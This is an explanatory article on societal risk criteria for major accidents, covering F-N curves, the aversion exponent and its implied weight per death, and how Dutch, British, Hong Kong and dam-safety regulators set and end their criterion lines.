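# Aversion to large accidents in societal risk criteria, and where the criteria stop

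## What is an F-N criterion line, and what does its slope mean?

Societal risk criteria are limits that governments and safety regulators set on accidents that could kill many people at once, such as a toxic release from a chemical plant or the collapse of a dam. Regulators usually draw the limit as a line on a graph, with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents on the vertical axis. The line slopes downward because regulators want deadlier accidents to be much rarer. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, gives examples from the Netherlands, Britain and Hong Kong for industrial hazards and from the United States and Canada for dams. Some of these lines, including the Dutch one, are so steep that one accident with a hundred deaths counts for more than a hundred accidents with one death each. Other regulators give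 large accidents no extra weight, and engineers have long disputed whether anyone should.

### Individual and societal risk

The simplest measure of a hazard is individual risk, the yearly chance that it kills one particular person. Suppose a chemical plant keeps a tank of toxic gas beside a town of 5,000 people. The tank bursts on average once in a million years, and the gas would then kill everyone in the town. Each resident therefore has a one in a million chance of dying this way each year. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial safety, took one in a million a year as the level below which a risk to an individual is "broadly acceptable", and put the risk of death from electricity at about the same level. Its upper limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers.

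The plant is safe for each neighbour but could still kill a town. If its only neighbours were a family of five in a farmhouse, each of them would run the same individual risk as each resident of the town, although the worst accident would be a thousand times smaller. Individual risk does not measure how many people die together, so regulators use societal risk (group risk in Dutch practice), which is the risk that a hazard kills many people at once.

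Individual risk also leaves out how many people a hazard affects. In TU Delft's example, technical faults in a car cause a death with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per car per year. With 1,000 cars on the road, the faults kill an average of 0.01 people a year, and with 10 million cars they kill 100, though the risk to each driver is the same. British planning advice long had a similar gap. In 2009 HSE still based its advice on new housing near hazardous sites on individual risk. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*, acknowledged that this advice took account of the people in the new development but not those who already lived nearby.

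### Building an F-N curve

An F-N curve shows how often a hazard produces accidents of each size. To draw one, an analyst lists the accidents that could happen and estimates a frequency, f, and a death toll, n, for each. Here are three invented accidents at one plant.

| Accident | Deaths (n) | Frequency per year (f) | Expected deaths per year (f × n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in a loading bay | 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
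| Explosion of a storage vessel | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| Release of toxic gas | 300 | 0.00001 | 0.003 |
| All three | | | 0.009 |

The last column gives the expected deaths, or the average number of deaths a year. This is the sum of each accident's size times its frequency. Safety engineers also call it the potential loss of life. For this plant it is 0.009, or about one death every 111 years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, risk analysts began using the word "risk" for this average with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents, and some accept no other meaning.

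The curve itself plots F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N *or more* people. It is easiest to build from the largest accident backwards:

- Only the gas release can kill between 21 and 300 people or more, so F(N) is 0.00001 over that whole range. Beyond 300 it is zero.
- The explosion joins in at 20 deaths. From 20 down to 3, F(N) is 0.00001 + 0.0002 = 0.00021.
- At 2 deaths and at 1, all three accidents count, and F(N) is 0.00121.

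The result is a staircase that never rises as N grows. Death tolls and frequencies both range over many orders of magnitude, so analysts draw it with both axes logarithmic, where each division along an axis multiplies the value by ten.

Adding up F(N) on this staircase for every whole number of deaths gives the expected deaths. The first two values give 2 × 0.00121 = 0.00242, the next eighteen give 18 × 0.00021 = 0.00378, and the last 280 give 280 × 0.00001 = 0.0028. The total is 0.009, the same figure as in the table. The two match because an accident that kills 20 people adds its frequency to each value from F(1) to F(20), so it contributes twenty times its frequency to the sum. Equivalently, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve* states, the expected deaths equal the area under the F-N curve. That area is hard to judge by eye on logarithmic axes, where the strip from 100 to 1,000 deaths looks as wide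 as the strip from 1 to 10.

The right-hand end of any F-N curve, where the large death tolls lie, is also its least certain part. Small accidents happen often enough to leave records, but London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks*, which reposts a text on safety engineering, points out that very rare accidents leave little or no operating experience, and analysts have to estimate them with models.

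### The criterion line

A criterion line is a limit on the same graph. The hazard's F-N curve should lie below it at every N. The usual formula is

F(N) = C / N^α

where C is the frequency that the regulator allows for accidents with one or more deaths, and α, the aversion exponent, sets how quickly the allowance shrinks as the death toll grows. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C − α log N, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. That is why engineers speak of the exponent as the slope. TU Delft adds a third ingredient, the cut-offs, which are points where the regulator stops the line.

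With α = 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, and engineers call the line neutral. With α = 2, they must be a hundred times as rare. The difference soon becomes large, as an invented line with C = 0.01 shows.

| Deaths (N) | Highest frequency, α = 1 | Highest frequency, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 100 years | once in 100 years |
| 10 | once in 1,000 years | once in 10,000 years |
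| 100 | once in 10,000 years | once in 1 million years |
| 1,000 | once in 100,000 years | once in 100 million years |

The plant with three accidents passes the neutral line. Its curve is at 0.00021 for 20 deaths, where the limit is 0.0005, and at 0.00001 for 300 deaths, where the limit is about 0.000033. It fails the line with α = 2, exceeding the limit by a factor of 8.4 at 20 deaths and 90 at 300. To comply, the operator would have to make the gas release rarer than once in 9 million years. The tank beside the town of 5,000 has a one-in-a-million frequency, which is half the limit on the neutral line but 2,500 times the limit on the line with α = 2.

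### What the slope implies about each death

A hazard with only one possible accident, which kills exactly N people at frequency f, makes the meaning of the exponent easy to derive. Its F-N curve runs level at height f as far as N and then drops to zero. The criterion line falls all the way, so the curve comes closest to it at N, and the hazard is just tolerable when

f = C / N^α, or equivalently f × N^α = C.

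A regulator who uses this line therefore treats two such hazards as equally bad whenever f × N^α is the same for both. The regulator would get the same result by assigning an accident with N deaths a badness of N^α, so that a single death has a badness of 1, and capping the average badness per year at C. A rule that assigns badness to accidents in this way is called a disutility function. *F-N Criterion lines*, a lecture by the risk consultant Høj, describes the slope of the line as equivalent to the exponent in the disutility function.

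Dividing the badness N^α among the N people who die gives each death a weight of

N^α / N = N^(α−1).

The implied weight per death is the number of single deaths that one death counts for in an accident that kills N people. If α = 1, the weight is always 1, however many people die in the accident. If α = 2, the weight is N, so each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts as 100 single deaths, and the whole accident counts as 10,000. If α = 3, each of those 100 deaths counts as 10,000 single deaths.

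Høj converts these weights into money, starting from 7 million Swiss francs as the value of preventing one death. With α = 2, preventing a death in an accident that kills 1,000 is worth 7 billion francs, and the whole accident has a badness of 7 trillion francs. He compares such sums with the yearly output of all countries in the world, which he puts at under 100 trillion francs, and concludes that analysts would do better to estimate the indirect consequences of large accidents directly.

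The weight N^(α−1) is exact only for a hazard with a single accident size. On the neutral line with C = 0.01, any single-size hazard that just meets the limit has expected deaths of 0.01 a year. Høj also considers a hazard whose curve touches that line at every whole number of deaths. If the curve runs to 1,000, expected deaths are 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 a year, so two hazards that both just pass can differ 7.5-fold in expected deaths. Evans and Verlander (1997) used difficulties of this sort to argue against criterion lines in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk*. For hazards with mixed accident sizes, the weight is best read as a guide to how the line treats large accidents relative to small ones.

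The exponent α is a value judgement. Engineers can estimate how often a tank will burst and how many people the gas will reach, but they cannot measure α. Someone has to decide how much worse it is for a hundred people to die in one accident than in a hundred separate ones. Choosing α = 1 is also a value judgement, that it is no worse. TU Delft explains the choice of α = 2 by public aversion to accidents with many deaths, but a regulator who accepts that people feel this aversion must still decide whether it should set the limit. HSE acknowledged the role of values in 2001, describing the boundaries of tolerable risk as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation, reflecting the value preferences of the parties involved.

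The criterion line is straight by convention. According to *Risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, a University of California report for the US Department of Energy, a curve with a varying slope would also express aversion to large accidents, as long as it stays steeper than −1.

### Three zones

A single criterion line separates the risks a regulator forbids from all others. Many regulators add a second line to separate risks that an operator must keep working to reduce from risks too small to bother with. The two lines divide the graph into three zones. HSE developed this scheme for nuclear power stations in the 1980s and later extended it to other industries.

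Above the upper line the risk is intolerable, and the regulator rules the activity out, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Below the lower line the risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not usually ask for more. Between the lines the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this British duty the operator must keep cutting the risk until the cost of a further cut would grossly exceed its benefit. HSE defined "tolerable" as society's willingness to live with a risk for the sake of benefits, in the confidence that someone is properly controlling it.

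Suppose the upper line is the neutral one with C = 0.01 and the lower line lies a hundred times below it. The plant with three accidents then falls in the middle zone at every N. Its operator could halve the frequency of the gas release with a second containment wall, which would prevent 0.0015 deaths a year, or 0.03 over twenty years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £60,000. The operator would have to build the wall if it cost £70,000, which is not grossly more than the benefit, but could decline if it cost £10 million. If the regulator also applied an aversion exponent of α = 2 to this calculation, each of the 300 deaths would count 300 times, the benefit would rise to £18 million, and the operator would have to build the wall even at £10 million.

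HSE called its figures "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", and for accidents with many deaths it published only one point, a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on accidents causing 50 or more deaths. The framework remains in force. In June 2025 HSE said it was moving the text to web pages and did not intend to change the principles. In *Risk informed regulatory decision making*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees British nuclear sites, still treats the tolerability of risk as central to its decisions.

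### Frequencies and events that can happen only once

The F in an F-N curve is a frequency, meaning the average number of events per year. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) defines the curve by adding up frequencies, as in the example above, while TU Delft builds it from the probability that an accident happens within a year. For rare accidents the two numbers are almost the same. If accidents strike independently at a steady rate of 0.01 a year, the probability of at least one in a given year is 0.00995. Over a century the two differ much more. The expected number of accidents is 1, but the probability of at least one is 63%, because some centuries have more than one accident. Unlike a probability, a frequency can also exceed 1, as it does for road deaths.

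A frequency makes most sense for an event that can recur. The loading bay can burn, reopen and burn again, and an inspector could check over many plants and years whether fires happen once in a thousand plant-years. Because the town can be destroyed only once, "once in a million years" has to mean a one in a million chance in each year that the town still exists, and there can be no record of past destructions to confirm the figure.

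The yearly form is even harder to apply to a single act. Suppose engineers dismantle an old dam in one operation, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it collapses and kills 100 people. On the neutral line with C = 0.01, the limit for 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year. If the regulator assigns the whole chance to the year of the operation, the risk is ten times the limit. If the regulator spreads it over the fifty years in which the valley will benefit from the removal, the risk is 1 in 50,000 a year and the project passes, though the people below the dam face the same chance of dying either way.

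## How much extra weight do Dutch, British and other regulators give to large accidents?

Under the Dutch line for chemical plants, each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 100 deaths in accidents that kill one person each. The weight is about six under an index that Britain's HSE has used to screen hazardous sites, and one under the lines that HSE sketched in 2009 for advice on new housing. The two governments were regulating much the same kinds of plant in the same decades. Their officials explained where the lines start more fully than why they slope as they do, so part of the history of these weights has to be inferred.

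### The Dutch square

The Dutch line goes back to liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a motor fuel that filling stations store under pressure. If a tank of LPG fails in a fire, the liquid boils at once, the vessel bursts and a fireball usually follows. In 1978 TNO, a Dutch research organisation, took on a study of LPG safety, and in 1983 it reported three measures of the risk: expected deaths, individual risk and group risk. TNO did not judge whether the risks were acceptable.

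The Dutch government made that judgement with a formula. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, a Delft doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy (Jongejan 2008), officials first developed the line with C = 0.001 a year and α = 2 for LPG filling stations and later applied it to every plant under the Seveso directive, the European law on major industrial accidents. The line allows an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, one with 100 or more once in 10 million years, and one with 1,000 or more once in a billion years. The invented plant with three accidents would exceed it 84-fold at 20 deaths and 900-fold at 300.

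Ale, who helped make Dutch third-party risk policies from the early stages, writes in *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (2023) that they developed rapidly in the 1970s and 1980s. He adds that major accidents and the public's reaction to them have almost always driven the rules for hazardous industries. The founding document is *Premises for Risk Management*, which the government sent to parliament in 1989 with its National Environment Plan. According to the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Not all risks are equal* (1995), that paper moved the assessment of environmental risk to the centre of interest.

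The exponent of 2 most plausibly reflects a political judgement that officials expressed as a round number. Jongejan writes that the societal criteria are meant to prevent large accidents from happening too often. Many small accidents can pass almost unnoticed, he notes, whereas one with many deaths can shock a nation. He also points to psychological studies in which a hazard's potential for catastrophe helps to explain how risky people judge it to be. Public aversion, which TU Delft also cites, is a reason for some exponent above 1, but it would support 1.5 or 3 as well as it supports 2.

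The Netherlands squares the number of deaths when it assesses chemical plants, but not when it assesses floods, its largest hazard. After more than 1,800 people drowned in the North Sea flood of 1953, a government committee chose safety standards by weighing the cost of higher dikes against the average future losses they would prevent. Jongejan notes that the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences value deaths linearly, which amounts to α = 1. With the exponent of 2 used for chemical plants, each death in a flood as deadly as that of 1953 would have counted more than 1,800 times.

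### The same slope on roads and railways

In the 1990s the government extended the criterion to the transport of dangerous goods. A route has no natural boundary, and its group risk rises with the length of the stretch considered. Officials chose one kilometre because that gave the clearest and most practicable results. In *Risico-normering vervoer gevaarlijke stoffen* (Tweede Kamer, 1996), a policy paper for the Dutch lower house, ministers set the value for each kilometre at 1 in 10,000 a year for 10 deaths and 1 in a million for 100. These values again give α = 2, with C ten times higher than for plants.

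According to the paper, ministers thought the risks of transport were generally acceptable, so they tied the standard to the existing risk. Analysts made rough calculations for about 3,000 locations, and ministers picked a level that only a limited number would exceed, because each of those might need costly measures. Ministers described the choice as pragmatic and not a matter of principle.

That remark concerns the height of the line. The slope matches the one for plants, and ministers said they had followed the existing policy for plants in their concepts and in how flexibly they applied the standards. They could hardly have derived an exponent from the accident record. Between 1978 and 1992 the authorities received reports of about 300 road incidents with dangerous goods, 138 of which involved a release of the load, but no reports of deaths caused by the load. The paper dealt with accidents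 that had not yet happened, such as a chlorine release that could kill hundreds, so their frequencies had to come from models.

### A value to justify against

The Dutch line has an exponent of 2, but exceeding it was never prohibited. The *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), the decree on safety around hazardous plants, set a hard limit only on individual risk. Apart from some transitional cases, an authority could not allow homes, schools or hospitals where a person who stayed permanently would face a chance of death above 1 in a million a year. For group risk, which the decree defined at 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, the authority had to explain its decision, stating how many people were present around the plant, how large the group risk was, and how much of it came from the proposed change.

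The Dutch usually call the line the "orientation value". *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen*, a study of chemical plants by the environment ministry (Ministerie van VROM), states that group risk had no hard legal limits. The 1996 transport paper likewise let authorities depart from the value if they gave reasons. A decree in the Staatsblad (2013) defined the orientation value for transport routes as the line through the same points.

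Suppose a town wants to build flats near a plant, and the flats would raise the frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths to 1 in 3 million a year, more than three times the orientation value. A hard limit would rule the plan out, but the 2004 decree allowed it if the individual risk stayed within its limit and the council explained its reasons. The council might argue that residents could get out quickly and that the fire service had good access. The weight of 100 per death therefore determined when an authority had to justify its decision, and the authority could still decide that the benefits were worth the risk.

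According to the Ministerie van VROM, two Dutch advisory councils also criticised the line. They found group risk hard to use in government, partly because it is neither a single number nor a contour on a map. They also thought it uneven, since the same value applied to a simple filling station and a large chemical complex. The arithmetic supports the second criticism. Ten filling stations that each just meet the value for 100 deaths have a combined frequency of 1 in a million a year. A complex with ten similar tanks must keep its total to 1 in 10 million a year, so each tank is allowed only a tenth of the frequency allowed for a filling station.

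Jongejan regards societal criteria as a matter of efficiency, meaning how much safety society gets for its money. On that view, regulators should allow a different line wherever reducing the risk costs much more or much less than average, rather than make the criteria more uniform.

### What changed in 2024

The Environment and Planning Act, which merged most Dutch planning and environmental law, took effect in January 2024. Omgevingsweb, a Dutch website on environmental law, describes the orientation value and the duty to justify as part of the earlier rules. An authority deciding on a permit now considers individual risk contours, possible knock-on accidents between neighbouring plants, and "attention areas", the zones around a hazard where people indoors would not be protected well enough from a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud without extra measures.

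Group risk still matters inside the attention areas, but these are smaller than the zones that authorities used to consider. In the draft rules, the zone for a toxic cloud shrank by a factor of four to six. The exponent also no longer has a formal role. An authority weighing a possible accident with 100 deaths against the need for housing now has no line to compare it with, so the weight it gives those deaths is implicit in its decision and can vary from one town to the next.

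### Britain's single point

The British criterion comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames estuary, which had a cluster of oil and gas installations close to a large residential population. HSE published a study of the danger to residents in 1978. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE took that decision as evidence of what society would accept, and derived from it the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident causing 50 or more deaths. A government advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances.

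HSE's limit applies more broadly than the Dutch one. It covers a "single major industrial activity", which can be a cross-country pipeline, a railway line that carries dangerous goods, or everything one company runs on a site. HSE warned that its criteria might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

A point has no slope. Multiplying 50 deaths by 1 in 5,000 gives 0.01, so a neutral line through the point is F(N) = 0.01 / N. That is the line with C = 0.01 from the invented examples above. A line with α = 2 through the same point is F(N) = 0.5 / N². The two agree at 50 deaths and differ everywhere else:

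| Deaths (N) | Neutral line through HSE's point | Line with α = 2 through HSE's point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 100 years | once in 2 years |
| 10 | once in 1,000 years | once in 200 years |
| 50 | once in 5,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| 100 | once in 10,000 years | once in 20,000 years |
| 1,000 | once in 100,000 years | once in 2 million years |

Under the steeper line, a plant that killed someone every two years would be tolerable, so anyone who wanted a British criterion averse to large accidents would have had to bend the line or choose a second anchor point. In 2001 HSE referred readers to another publication for ways to extend the existing anchor point to other death tolls.

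The neutral slope dates from when HSE began to consider societal risk in its planning advice. O'Donnell presented three comparison lines that divided the graph into four bands, from "broadly acceptable" to "serious concern or intolerable". The scheme drew on a framework that industry was developing and on established anchor points, including the one from 2001. It had no explicit aversion to large accidents. He also wrote that Britain did not yet have widely agreed societal risk criteria.

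While this work was going on, HSE commissioned a report on aversion from the consultancy ERM. The consultants found some support for considering the scale of an accident in the decision as a whole, but the balance of opinion was against building it into the numerical estimate. On that advice, analysts would count every death once when calculating the risk, and decision-makers could then consider how large the worst accident might be. The neutral lines reflect this division and do not imply that HSE thought scale irrelevant.

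The point had limited practical effect. Between 2001 and 2004, HSE estimated the societal risk around every site covered by the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations, the British version of the Seveso rules. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the 2001 point. HSE's *Progress with societal risk around onshore, non-nuclear major hazards* (2009), a notice for a technical seminar, gives about 55 as the number of sites likely to need new policies. After a consultation in 2007, ministers agreed that work should begin on putting societal risk into practice. HSE ran trials with three local planning authorities, whose areas contained seven major hazard sites, and planned to introduce the method in 2010 or 2011.

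The individual-risk thresholds in HSE's planning advice were separate from the 50-death point. For most housing in 2001, HSE advised against a significant development where a resident's risk exceeded 10 in a million a year, raised no safety objection below 1 in a million, and looked more closely at cases in between. HSE could be strict because refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making an existing site safer.

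### The risk integral

HSE also uses a tool that does include aversion. A risk integral condenses a whole F-N curve into one number by multiplying the frequency of each accident by its death toll raised to a power, and adding up the results:

risk integral = sum of f × n^a

When a = 1, the sum is the expected number of deaths per year. When a is above 1, it is the average yearly disutility, calculated with a function like the one behind a sloping line. O'Donnell lists several versions of the sum, which generally include such an aversion factor. In the version HSE used for screening, a is about 1.4, so each death in an accident that kills 100 people has a weight of 100^0.4, or about 6.3.

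For the plant with three accidents, the choice of a changes which accident dominates:

| Accident | Share of the total, a = 1 | Share of the total, a = 1.4 | Share of the total, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (2 deaths) | 22% | 6% | less than 1% |
| Explosion (20 deaths) | 44% | 29% | 8% |
| Gas release (300 deaths) | 33% | 65% | 91% |

An inspector who ranked the accidents by expected deaths would start with the explosion. With the exponent of 1.4, the gas release comes first.

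An agency can use a neutral limit alongside an averse index because they serve different purposes. HSE had about 1,400 sites to examine and needed to decide which files to open first, and sites are easier to rank by a single number than by 1,400 curves. If the index overstates the importance of large accidents, HSE examines a few sites more closely than it had to, but if a limit does so, an operator may have to close a unit or a town may lose a housing estate. The extra weight therefore needs a much stronger case in a limit. HSE also had little basis for a firm exponent. In 2001 it wrote that adding up risks of this kind might call for weighting factors for which no generally agreed values existed, so its exponent of 1.4 is best understood as a working assumption.

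O'Donnell was wary of the index even as a tool. He noted that it becomes less accurate for accidents with many deaths, where the estimates are most uncertain and the exponent magnifies any error. He also warned of "salami slicing", in which a developer splits a large project into small ones. Suppose a gas cloud would kill everyone in a new estate of 300 people. With a = 1.4, the estate scores 2,937 times the frequency of the release. If the developer instead applies for three estates of 100 people and HSE scores each separately, they total only 1,893 times the frequency, about a third less, although the same people face the same cloud.

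### Other regulators

O'Donnell found no widely agreed criteria in Britain, but in the same year a review by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2009) concluded that European practice had converged on a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for accidents with one death, falling by a factor of 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. Those are the C and the α of the Dutch line for plants, which suggests that some countries adopted the Dutch numbers or took them from a common source. The British neutral lines show, however, that the convergence was incomplete.

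The limit for individual risk has spread in a similar way. Jongejan recounts research that traced the figure of one in a million to a cancer study by two scientists, who needed a number for "negligible" risk and proposed one in 10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency later settled on one in a million, and regulators in other countries adopted it.

Elsewhere, some criteria are neutral and others give large accidents extra weight. Engineers usually describe Hong Kong's line for hazardous installations, which starts at 1 in 1,000 a year for one or more deaths, as neutral. They also describe the main dam guidelines as neutral, those of Australia's national committee on large dams and the US Bureau of Reclamation. The Bureau's guideline is 0.001 expected deaths a year. Switzerland is usually listed with the Dutch, at α = 2. New South Wales is in between, with α = 1.5, which gives each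 death in an accident with 100 victims a weight of 10.

### The criteria compared

The table shows the criteria from official Dutch, British and Danish publications. The last column gives the implied weight per death in an accident that kills 100 people.

| Criterion | Anchor | α | Applies to | Legal force | Weight at 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, plants | 10 deaths, 1 in 100,000 a year | 2 | one establishment | until 2024, a value to justify against | 100 |
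| Netherlands, transport | 10 deaths, 1 in 10,000 a year | 2 | one kilometre of route | until 2024, a value to justify against | 100 |
| Britain, HSE's 2001 point | 50 deaths, 1 in 5,000 a year | none | one site, pipeline or railway line | guideline for "intolerable" | not defined |
| Britain, 2009 comparison lines | the 2001 point, among others | 1 | one site | proposal for planning advice | 1 |
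| Britain, risk integral | none | about 1.4 | one site | screening only | 6.3 |
| Denmark, summary of European practice | 1 death, 1 in 1,000 a year | 2 | hazardous plants | review of practice, not law | 100 |

The slope accounts for only part of the difference between countries. At 100 deaths, the Dutch line for plants allows 1 in 10 million a year, and the neutral line through HSE's point allows 1 in 10,000, a thousand times more. The British line is already ten times higher at one death. The remaining factor of 100 arises because the Dutch limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, while the British one falls in proportion to it. The consequences of exceeding the lines also differ, since a British site above its line is in the region HSE calls intolerable, while a Dutch authority could approve a plan above the orientation value if it gave its reasons.

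The length of route that a criterion covers matters as much as its slope. If a railway carried chlorine for 100 kilometres through towns, with every kilometre exactly at the Dutch transport value, accidents with 100 or more deaths would happen somewhere on the route once in 10,000 years. The neutral British line allows the same frequency for the whole railway. The Dutch total would be ten times the British limit for accidents with 10 or more deaths, and a tenth of it for accidents with 1,000 or more. On a 1,000-kilometre line, the Dutch criterion would be the more lenient one at 100 deaths, even though the frequency it allows falls with the square of the number of deaths.

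Limits per plant also don't cap the national total risk, which can rise as companies build more plants. If all of Britain's 1,400 or so sites ran exactly at the neutral line, accidents with 100 or more deaths would happen about once in seven years. If they all ran at the Dutch line, such accidents would happen about once in 7,000 years. HSE's count of sites exceeding the 2001 point shows that most British sites run well below the neutral line.

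## Where do the criterion lines stop, and why?

The Dutch decree on hazardous plants gave values for accidents with 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, but none for 10,000. HSE's 2001 guidance gave a value for 50 deaths and none for higher death tolls. Every criterion has a cut-off, which is the death toll at which it ends. How the criterion ends determines how often the regulator would tolerate an accident larger than any on the graph.

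### Four endings

In the simplest case, the line stops where the graph's axis ends, and the regulator gives no figure for larger accidents. A regulator can instead draw a vertical line at some death toll, which bars anything larger. A third option is a frequency floor, where the line stops falling at a set frequency, however many people an accident could kill. Fourth, the regulator can ask for special review beyond some toll and leave the number open.

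A regulator could end the neutral line with C = 0.01 from the earlier examples at 1,000 deaths, where the line allows accidents with that many deaths or more once in 100,000 years. If the line continued, it would allow accidents with 10,000 or more deaths once in a million years. The four endings give other results for accidents of that size.

| Ending | Rule above 1,000 deaths | Highest frequency at 10,000 deaths |
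|---|---|---|
| The axis ends | none stated | not stated |
| Vertical cut-off | no accident allowed | zero |
| Frequency floor | limit stays at its value for 1,000 deaths | once in 100,000 years |
| Review clause | officials examine each case | whatever they decide |

The criterion in the first row still limits accidents beyond the point where its line stops. An accident with 10,000 deaths also counts as one with 1,000 or more, so its frequency cannot exceed 1 in 100,000 a year without breaking the limit at 1,000. A line that stops therefore has the same effect as a frequency floor at its last value, as long as the analyst has included the larger accident in the curve.

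A floor also works against any aversion in the sloping part of the line. Suppose an accident at one hazard would kill 1,000 people and an accident at another would kill 10,000. If the floor is at 1 in 100,000 a year, both are just tolerable at that frequency. The regulator therefore treats the two accidents as equally bad, so each death in the larger one counts a tenth as much. A vertical cut-off has the opposite effect, because it bans accidents above a certain size however unlikely they are, and no finite weight per death would justify that.

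### Where the published lines end

The Dutch line for plants stops at 1,000 deaths, where it allows a frequency of 1 in a billion a year. Because F(N) is the frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, the same limit applies at 10,000 deaths. If the line continued with its exponent of 2, the limit there would be 1 in 100 billion a year. The transport values that ministers published in 1996 stop at 100 deaths, where they allow 1 in a million a year for each kilometre.

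HSE's 2001 point gives even less guidance. Because 50 is the only death toll it specifies, the point by itself rules out an accident with 10,000 deaths only if the frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. In practice the ALARP duty would also apply, and for an accident of that size it would require far more than the point does.

An older British line goes further, though it is not clear how far. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) describes a neutral line that a government advisory committee drew for ports handling dangerous substances. The committee anchored it to the risk at Canvey Island, which it put at 1 in 5,000 a year for 500 deaths. If extended to 10,000 deaths, the line would allow 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE's 2001 point is also based on Canvey and uses 1 in 5,000 a year, but for 50 deaths, which makes it ten times stricter. Elsewhere, the 1992 document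 gives 1 in 5,000 as the chance of an accident at Canvey with more than 1,500 casualties, presumably including the injured. The frequency stayed the same while the toll differed between texts, so the precise death toll probably mattered less to the officials than the judgement that Canvey was just tolerable.

Dam guidelines are the usual examples of the other two endings. As engineers generally describe it, the 2003 guideline of Australia's national committee on large dams lowers the allowed frequency of failure in inverse proportion to the death toll, until it reaches 1 in 100,000 a year at 100 deaths. For existing dams, the limit then stays level for any higher toll. The usual explanation for this floor is that engineers cannot assure a lower frequency for a real dam with present knowledge. At 10,000 deaths, the floor allows an average of 0.1 deaths a year, a hundred times the US Bureau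 of Reclamation's guideline of 0.001. The Bureau's chart, as usually described, has a review clause for failures that could kill more than 1,000 people but are rarer than 1 in a million a year. For these, it specifies a thorough evaluation and no further limit.

The Hong Kong Planning Department sets a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths and extends it down to a frequency of once in a billion years.

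| Criterion | Where the numbers stop | Ending | Highest frequency at 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, plants | 1,000 deaths | axis ends | 1 in a billion a year |
| Netherlands, transport | 100 deaths | axis ends | 1 in a million a year per kilometre |
| Britain, 2001 point | 50 deaths | single point | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Hong Kong, hazardous installations | 1,000 deaths | vertical cut-off | 1 in a billion a year |
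| Australia, existing dams (2003) | 100 deaths | frequency floor | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| US Bureau of Reclamation, dams | 1,000 deaths | review clause | case by case |

The Dutch and Hong Kong criteria both reach about 1 in a billion. The Dutch line has fallen to that level where it ends, while Hong Kong's neutral line is still at about 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths and then drops a thousandfold.

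### Hong Kong's limit at 1,000 deaths

Hong Kong's cut-off is meant "to avoid major disasters resulting in more than 1000 deaths", according to the Planning Department. Hung and Lee (2020), who both worked in the city's Environmental Protection Department, write in *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* that the government pays special attention to accidents with many deaths because so many people live close together. They say the cut-off is particularly important for keeping hazardous installations away from populated areas, and new housing away from the installations.

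In mid-2019 Hong Kong had 6,880 people per square kilometre of land. Officials look closely at new development within a consultation zone of up to a kilometre in radius around each installation. At the average density, about 21,600 people would live in a zone of the maximum size, and more would live in one near a town, since only about a quarter of the land is built up. A cut-off at 1,000 deaths therefore rules out accidents that could happen there, whereas it would rarely make any difference in a thinly populated region.

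The government first published the cut-off in 1990, in interim guidelines for new installations, extensions of old ones and new buildings nearby. The 1993 guidelines kept it, also applied it to existing installations, and added an ALARP zone in the middle. The guidelines are not rigid standards, and senior officials decide whether to go beyond them.

The cut-off at 1,000 deaths makes sense as a planning rule but would be very odd as a moral judgement. An official who has to decide whether a chlorine store may stand beside a housing estate needs a clear point at which to refuse, and 1,000 is a round number. But the frequency limit drops from about 1 in a million a year for an accident that could kill 1,000 people to 1 in a billion for one that could kill 1,001, and it stays there for all larger accidents. If these limits measured how bad the accidents are, one more death would make an accident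 a thousand times worse, and an accident with 100,000 deaths would be no worse than one with 1,001.

The cut-off was also feasible because the government could relocate hazardous installations or make them safer. It moved oil and explosives depots away from urban sites and had equipment installed at water treatment works to absorb leaking chlorine. In 1997 it opened an explosives depot in caverns by a bay with no road access, replacing one nearer the city. Hung and Lee report that about 83,000 people faced an individual risk above 1 in 100,000 a year in 1987, about 1,500 in 1995 and none from 2000, although the number rose to about 8,000 in the late 1990s as waterworks used more chlorine. They add that all the installations now comply with the guidelines.

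### Frequencies too small to check

The cut-off at 1,000 deaths does not apply below a frequency of 1 in a billion a year, because Hung and Lee regard such a frequency as "effectively non-credible". An accident with more than 1,000 deaths is therefore permissible if the analyst calculates that it is rarer than this.

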